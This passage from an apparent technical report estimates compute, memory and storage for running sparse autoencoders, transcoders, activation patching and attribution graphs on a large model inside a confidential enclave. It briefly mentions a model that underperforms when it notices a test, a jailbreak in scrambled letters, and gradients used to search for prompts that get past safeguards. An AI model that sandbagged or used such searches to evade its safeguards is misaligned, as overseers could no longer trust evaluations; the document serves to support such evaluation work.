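Reusing activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64, but smaller sets reduced quality. A sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features, trained on 128 million vectors in total, reached an explained variance of 0.580 when 1 million activations were repeated 128 times, compared with 0.639 when every vector was new.

Koriagin and colleagues describe the declining value of repetition with an effective number of activations,

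N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))],

where U is the number of distinct activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how many repeats remain useful. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeated activation is worth almost as much as a new one. When R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing. Their published coefficients imply an R* of about 24 for 16,000 features and 8 for 128,000, so larger SAEs can reuse their data fewer times.

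The number of activations needed doubled each time the number of features doubled. If that continued, an SAE with 262,144 features would need 320 million activations, and one with a million features would need 1.28 billion. For one layer of Kimi K2, these sets would take 3.5 TB and 14 TB after compression, instead of 33 TB. The smaller set would fit in the 6.9 TB left on the B300 server's large drive.

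The fitted formula gives much lower estimates, about 205 million and 355 million, for a total of 3 billion vectors. But it implies that the need grew less than threefold between the smallest and largest SAEs in the table, while the measured increase was eightfold. Doubling is the safer rule, though both estimates go beyond the sizes and models the team tested.

| Supplying 3 billion vectors to an SAE with 262,144 features | Disk | Running the model on one node | Data sent from host to GPU |
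|---|---|---|---|
| Store all activations | 33 TB | 60 hours | 43 TB |
| Store 320 million and replay them | 3.5 TB | 6 hours | 43 TB |
| Rolling buffer on the GPUs | None | 60 hours | None |
| No buffer | None | 60 hours | None |

Replay saves disk space and model time but doesn't reduce transfers, because the SAE still reads 3 billion vectors in total. The figures in the transfer column apply if the CPU decompresses the stored data.

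The levelling-off also appeared in two other layers of Llama, three sizes of Qwen3 and two other SAE designs. The number of distinct activations needed depended on the text. With 32,000 features and 640 million vectors, it was 40 million for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text. Tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled that number in several cases. The main results also come from single runs, so a researcher should run a small trial on the actual model before deleting anything.

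An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its features are as interpretable as they could be. In the tests with 640 million vectors, reconstruction came close to its best with 40 million distinct activations for SAEs with 32,000 features and 80 million for those with 64,000. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when it becomes active, came close to their best only at 160 million for both sizes, though the differences in interpretability were small.

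A stored set can also miss rare features. If tokens were independent, a feature that appears with probability p per token would have a (1 − p)^U chance of never appearing among U activations. For a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens, this is 4% with 320 million activations and 67% with 40 million. Replaying the set doesn't add missing features, so an evaluator interested in rare hazards should add text about them to the set.

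Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs need much more training data to learn reproducible features than to reconstruct activations accurately. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, they compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features closely matched one in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even training on the full dataset may not give a perfect match, because earlier work they cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features.

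They did not test replay, so it is unclear whether 320 million reused activations would produce the same features as 3 billion new ones. An evaluator basing a safety claim on one feature should check that the feature reappears in a second SAE trained from a different starting point.

### What confidential mode adds

The closest measurements come from training language models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s, with these times per step:

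| Model | Without protection | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to the encrypted links between GPUs, because matrix multiplication and GPU memory ran at normal speed. They say the slowdown was larger at 8 bits because communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But the 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit step even without protection, so this explanation is incomplete.

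An SAE that fits on one GPU avoids this overhead because it sends nothing over those links. Slower commands and data loading should add little time. A training step for the smaller SAE takes about 0.4 seconds at H100 speed. If it uses 200 commands and confidential mode delays each by 20 microseconds, the step takes 1% longer. Loading the activations adds at most another 1.5%. To avoid losing weeks of work in a crash, the million-feature SAE's weights and Adam averages must be saved to the host. Copying these 150 GB takes about 15 seconds.

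If an SAE is too large for one GPU, the way researchers split it affects how much data the GPUs must exchange. If each GPU holds a full copy of the million-feature SAE and processes a different part of the batch, the GPUs must combine 30 GB of gradients after every step. This takes about 0.2 seconds at the 156 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for such exchanges on four B200s.

Giving each GPU an eighth of the features reduces the data sent between GPUs. Each GPU computes its part of x̂, and the GPUs then add up these partial vectors, which take 59 MB for a batch of 4,096. The GPUs must also identify the k strongest features across all eight, but each can then calculate the gradients for its own weights. With batches of 131,072 vectors, the partial vectors grow to 1.9 GB, still far less than the gradients.

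### One SAE per layer

Eight GPUs are most useful for training eight separate SAEs, one per GPU, which works well for a suite that covers every layer. Such a suite for Kimi K2 needs 61 SAEs. If each SAE has 262,144 features and the replay set contains 320 million tokens, saving all layers at once would take 215 TB.

A researcher could instead save the activations from eight layers at a time, train SAEs on them, delete them and continue with the next eight layers. This needs only 28 TB of disk. The model has to process the same text eight times, which takes about 51 hours in total. Training takes longer: at H100 speed, 3.3 days for each group and almost four weeks for the whole suite. The enclave also has to reload the model for each group, unless a second enclave does the training.

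### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, using the same equations as an SAE. With a million features, it has about 15 billion weights and takes as much memory to train as an SAE of the same size. It needs two vectors per token instead of one, so storing activations from one layer of Kimi K2 for 3 billion tokens takes 86 TB uncompressed. Koriagin and colleagues did not test replay on transcoders, but if it works as well as it does for SAEs, 320 million tokens would be enough, and their activations would take 9.2 TB.

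Cross-layer transcoders are much larger because each feature reads from one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. A 61-layer model needs 61 encoder matrices and 61 × 62 / 2 = 1,891 decoder matrices. With only 16,384 features per layer, that is 229 billion weights, compared with 14 billion for 61 ordinary transcoders of the same width.

At 16 bits, those weights take 458 GB. Gradients and 8-bit Adam averages bring the total to about 1.4 TB, which fits on eight B300s only if the language model runs elsewhere. The GPUs would have to exchange data at every step, so an overhead of 10% or more is likely. Even a replay set of 20 million tokens would take 35 TB, because each token needs vectors from all 61 layers.

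## Activation patching and attribution over many prompts

An SAE can show that a feature was active when a model gave an answer, but the feature may not have affected the answer. To find causes, researchers change activations inside the model and measure the effect. Measuring these effects exactly takes a very large number of runs. The usual approximation takes only a few, but it relies on gradients, which need more GPU memory than recording activations does.

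### One run for every swap

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model gives worse answers when it notices that it is being tested. The evaluator writes two prompts with the same number of tokens, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the ordinary prompt and keep its activations.
2. Run it on the test prompt, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the ordinary prompt.
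3. Measure how much the swap changed the answer, for example through the log-probability of the correct token.

If the swap restores the good answer, that activation probably carries the relevant information. The evaluator then repeats the second and third steps for every other component.

An enclave can handle each of these runs easily. For a 1,000-token prompt, the residual stream at all 61 layers of Kimi K2 takes 0.87 GB, and each run produces only one number. Replacing an activation a with a′ is the same as adding a′ − a at one token, so a researcher could adapt a steering tool such as vLLM-Lens. The model processes existing text without generating more, so slow commands add little delay if the software batches several altered copies of the prompt.

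The obstacle is the number of runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The table gives the equivalent for Kimi K2 with 1,000-token prompts, assuming the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reported for one eight-GPU node.

| What each run swaps | Runs per pair of prompts | Time for one pair | Time for 10,000 pairs |
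|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's feed-forward output, all tokens | 61 | 4.4 seconds | 12 hours |
| One attention head, all tokens | 3,904 | 4.6 minutes | 32 days |
| One layer's residual stream, one token | 61,000 | 73 minutes | 1.4 years |
| One neuron inside an active expert, one token | 1.1 billion | 2.5 years | 25,000 years |

A swap at layer 40 and token 600 changes nothing in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, so software can reuse the results already computed there. For swaps at a single token, this cuts the work to about a quarter on average, which is still far too much for swapping neurons one at a time.

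### Estimating all the swaps at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let M(a) be the score of the answer as a function of one activation a, with everything else held fixed, and let δ = a′ − a be the change that a swap would make. For a small δ,

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ,

where ∇M is the gradient of the score with respect to a. A forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component. One backward pass, which starts at the answer and works back through the layers, gives ∇M for every component. The software then needs only a dot product for each one.

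During training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, but half of that computes weight gradients, which attribution does not need. Attribution patching therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes per pair. At Goodfire's speed, 10,000 pairs of 1,000-token prompts would take 36 minutes, and this one job would cover every row of the table above.

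### Where the estimate goes wrong

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to one token with a weight of 0.99995. Small changes in the underlying score barely affect this weight, so the gradient is close to zero. A swap that lowers the score from 10 to −2 would cut the weight to 0.12, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.0005.

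The other is cancellation. An activation might raise the score by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero and the activation looks irrelevant.

To correct for saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This adds less than two forward passes. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. On Kimi K2 that means 61 more backward passes, or about 12 hours for 10,000 pairs. The GPU must also either keep the values from the forward pass until all 61 have finished or recompute them each time.

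An earlier paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the rest of the network. Including the next term of the approximation gives

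M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes as a changes. H depends on every layer between the component and the answer. The curvature at the component itself was a poor substitute: it was 2 to 66 times smaller and almost uncorrelated with the full value, and a correction based on it made the estimates far worse.

Their correction computes the extra term directly, in one step or in several smaller steps along the path from a to a′. The table shows the average error for the five most important components in each test, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

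| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names but leaves most of the error for facts, and in one case the one-step version more than doubled the error. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and none was a mixture of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a swap can make the router send a token to a different expert, causing a sudden jump that neither the gradient nor the second-order term can predict.

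The correction is also hard to justify given the computation it needs. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per attention head for one step and ten for five steps, while an exact swap of the head's output takes one forward pass. They suggest correcting only components with a poor reliability score, but this score contains the same second-order term, so calculating it for every head already requires the computation for the one-step correction. The correction saves time only if many heads can share the same passes.

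Kramár and colleagues recommend a procedure that is simpler for an evaluator in an enclave. The evaluator ranks the components with attribution patching, then checks the top-ranked ones with exact swaps. Checking 100 candidates on each of 10,000 pairs would take about 20 hours at Goodfire's speed. Exact swaps on random groups of the remaining components can also put a statistical limit on how much the ranking missed.

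### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching shows which components affected an answer, but not how they affected each other. An attribution graph adds those connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for two Anthropic models, using transcoder features in place of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Once someone has trained the transcoders, the method has four steps:

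1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active, on the order of a hundred per token. An "error node" for each token and layer holds whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values for this prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.
3. For each active feature, run a backward pass from that feature to everything before it. The strength of a connection is A = a·w, where a is the activation of the earlier feature and w is the gradient of the later feature's input with respect to it.
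4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features, because each needs its own backward pass. A 1,000-token prompt could need 100,000 passes. *circuit-tracer*, an open library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), therefore keeps at most 7,500 features by default and processes 256 at a time. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used the library to check code written by Gemma 2 2B, set the limit at 8,192 and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters to save memory.

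These backward passes stop at the feed-forward blocks, because the transcoder features stand in for them. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are in those blocks, so each pass does much less work than a full one. For the 744-billion-parameter model from the earlier memory budget, with a 1,000-token prompt and 262,144 features per layer, the GPUs would have to hold roughly the following:

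| Held in GPU memory besides the model | Size |
|---|---|
| Transcoder encoders for 61 layers | 229 GB |
| Frozen attention patterns | 7.8 GB |
| Gradients for 256 backward passes, one layer at a time | 3.7 GB |
| Table of connections for 7,500 features | 2.1 GB |
| Decoder vectors of the active features | 1.4 GB |
| Total | 244 GB |

This fits in the 314 GB or so that eight H200s have left after the model's weights, the working space and the confidential-mode reservation, but only because the full set of decoders stays in host memory or on disk. The library can load just the vectors it needs from there. A longer prompt of 8,192 tokens would not fit unless the software recalculated the attention patterns layer by layer, because storing them all takes 524 GB.

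Time is the tighter limit. If each of the 7,500 backward passes took as long as a full forward pass, one graph would take nine minutes and 10,000 graphs would take two months. Skipping the experts should make this several times faster, but the job would still occupy a server for weeks.

Pruning makes the results small enough to store. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and connections by a factor of 500, and lost about 20% of the explained influence on the answer. In the example above, 10,000 full graphs would take 21 TB. After pruning, each graph would have about a million connections and take 12.5 MB at 12 bytes per connection, for a total of 125 GB. An evaluator could export about 80 pruned graphs under the earlier example limit of 1 GB and would have to analyse the rest inside the enclave.

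The graphs also have gaps that matter for safety work. Because the method freezes attention, it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it identified B as correct. On a jailbreak attempt written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

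### The largest models traced so far

Anthropic has applied attribution graphs to the largest models, but it does not publish their sizes. It applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which it trained transcoders with up to 30 million features, and later used them as one of several practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Outsiders work with much smaller models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open library for producing graphs of popular open-weight models. The library now supports transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoder graphs to study how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters plan ahead. It describes open research on circuits in models above 8 billion parameters as still rare. The experiments took about one day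 on an H200 and can run much more slowly on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. The paper recommends 3 TB of free disk space.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built graphs from the model's own neurons instead of transcoders, keeping only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the output score being traced. This let them trace Qwen3 32B, split over several GPUs, without training anything first. Qwen3 32B appears to be the largest model for which an outside team has published detailed graphs.

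*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 70B among its models and describes cross-layer transcoders trained on 100 million tokens, though Ameisen and colleagues planned on 3 billion for a 9-billion-parameter model. The 2026 paper gives 65,536 features for Llama 70B. If every layer had that many, the decoders alone would have 1.7 trillion weights, about 25 times as many as the model. The paper's Llama 70B claim needs independent confirmation before an evaluator relies on it.

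The neuron method is also the only one with a published run time for 10,000 prompts. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100s, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. Kimi K2 uses about four times as many parameters per token. If run time grows in proportion, the same job would take about 12 hours on eight GPUs. This estimate applies only to prompts as short as these addition problems, and assumes that Kimi K2 would run as efficiently as a model that fits on one GPU.

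### Memory for one pair and for 10,000

A forward pass can discard each layer's internal values as soon as the next layer starts. A backward pass needs many of them again. Linear steps need nothing saved if the weights stay fixed, but every nonlinear step does. At Kimi K2's dimensions and 16 bits per number, with the attention layout assumed in the earlier memory budget, each token needs roughly the following per layer:

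| Saved for the backward pass | Bytes per token per layer |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalisation steps | 28,672 |
| Queries, keys, values and attention output | 36,864 |
| Two sets of values inside the nine active experts | 73,728 |
| Total | 139,264 |

Over 61 layers this comes to 8.5 MB per token, almost ten times the residual stream. Attribution patching also needs the residual stream of the second prompt, so one pair of 1,000-token prompts takes 9.4 GB and a pair of 8,192-token prompts takes 77 GB. The software doesn't have to store the gradients, because it can compute each dot product as the backward pass reaches the layer.

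Recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, reduces the memory needed. The software saves only the residual stream at each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward again to restore its internal values, then deletes them after use. The pair of 1,000-token prompts then takes 1.9 GB and the longer pair 15.5 GB. Recomputation adds one forward pass, which raises the total from about three passes to four.

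Memory use does not grow with the number of pairs, because the software can process them in batches. The 314 GB left on eight H200s could hold 33 of the shorter pairs at once, or 166 with recomputation, if each GPU stores a different share. Fewer would fit if the software kept a full copy of the residual stream on every GPU. For 10,000 pairs, the attribution scores take 1.2 GB at one 16-bit number per token per layer. Saving all the values from the forward and backward passes would take more than 90 TB.

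Short prompts therefore need no recomputation, but it becomes necessary for long records of a model's reasoning or tool use. Without recomputation, a pair of 32,000-token texts would take 300 GB, leaving almost no margin. A pair of 100,000-token texts would take 937 GB without recomputation and 189 GB with it.

### Recomputing values or sending them to the host

When GPU memory runs out, software can also move the saved values to host memory and fetch them back for the backward pass. On an ordinary server, this can be faster than recomputing them. In confidential mode, recomputing is faster, because encrypted transfers are about five times slower while the GPU still computes at almost full speed.

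The next table compares the options for 10,000 pairs. Only one prompt in each pair needs a backward pass, so the job covers 10 million tokens, and each token requires 7.6 MB of transfer each way. The figures are based on assumed transfer rates of 10 GB/s per GPU in confidential mode and 55 GB/s outside it.

| How the backward pass gets the values | Extra time without protection | Extra time in confidential mode |
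|---|---|---|
| Keep them in GPU memory | None | None |
| Recompute them | 12 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Send them to the host and back, eight GPUs | 6 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Send them to the host and back, one GPU | 46 minutes | 4.2 hours |

An ordinary server can also copy data while it computes, so much of the transfer adds no extra time, but confidential mode largely prevents this overlap. Recomputation is still better in the enclave as long as the model can process more than about 5,200 tokens per second.

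The same comparison shows when fetching stored activations is faster than recomputing them. At 14,000 tokens per second, recomputing one token takes 71 microseconds. In that time, one encrypted path carries 0.7 MB and eight carry 5.7 MB. The residual stream at all 61 layers takes 0.87 MB per token, so fetching it from host memory is faster than rerunning the model if all eight GPUs share the transfer, but slightly slower if it goes through only one. Fetching it from a disk that delivers 10 GB/s is also slightly slower than rerunning the model. A single layer takes only 14 KB per token, so it is nearly always worth keeping.

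### Why gradients are harder than hooks

All these run times are optimistic because they assume that the model runs as fast with gradients as it did when Goodfire ran it without them. Serving engines such as vLLM only run forward passes, and many of their fast routines for attention and experts have no backward version. A hook can copy an activation from such an engine, but it can't produce a gradient.

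A researcher therefore has to load the model in training software or a general library such as Transformers. In the vLLM-Lens benchmark, hooks in Transformers were about eight times slower than vLLM-Lens. That test generated new text, so the gap may be smaller when the model only processes existing text, but a job estimated at 36 minutes could still take several hours.

The developer of a closed model must already have code that computes gradients, because it needed that code to train the model. But bringing the code into the enclave adds a second body of secret software that both parties must approve, and the developer may consider its training code more sensitive than its serving code.

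Quantised weights also complicate the calculation. A linear step y = Wx multiplies by W on the way forward and by its transpose on the way back, but serving software arranges 8-bit and 4-bit weights and their scales only for the forward multiplication. The simplest solution is to convert the weights to 16 bits one layer at a time. One layer of the 744-billion-parameter model takes about 24 GB at 16 bits, or 3 GB per GPU. If the model also rounds its activations, the software has to ignore the rounding on the way back, because the exact gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The resulting gradient is for a slightly different model from the one that produced the answer.

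Confidential mode itself should add less. Gradients cross the encrypted links between GPUs just as activations do, so the 11% to 24% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured in training is the closest estimate. As in prefill, slow commands matter little if the batches are large.

### Input gradients in Pour Demain's design

Pour Demain's proposed evaluation system would give evaluators input gradients, which show how the model's answer would change if the vectors for the prompt's tokens changed slightly. Evaluators can use them to find the words that most influenced an answer, or to search for a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

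The backward pass has to go through every layer to reach the input, so a system that can compute input gradients already performs most of the computation that attribution patching requires. It would only need to record the activations from a second prompt and calculate the dot products during the backward pass.

Pour Demain does not appear to have tested activation patching or attribution in its enclave trial. The timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma report for the trial compare vLLM with and without vLLM-Lens, and neither setup computes gradients. No published work found so far describes activation patching, attribution patching or an attribution graph inside an enclave. Activation patching would be the easiest of the three to try, because it needs only the forward hooks that the trial showed to work.

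Raw gradients would also need stricter export rules than most results. In the last step of a typical model, the score for token v is uᵥ·x, where x is the final normalised vector and uᵥ is a row of the output weight matrix. The gradient of that score with respect to x is uᵥ. Anyone who exported this gradient for every token in the vocabulary would have copied the whole matrix, which in Kimi K2 takes about 2.3 GB. An enclave can avoid this by releasing only attribution scores.
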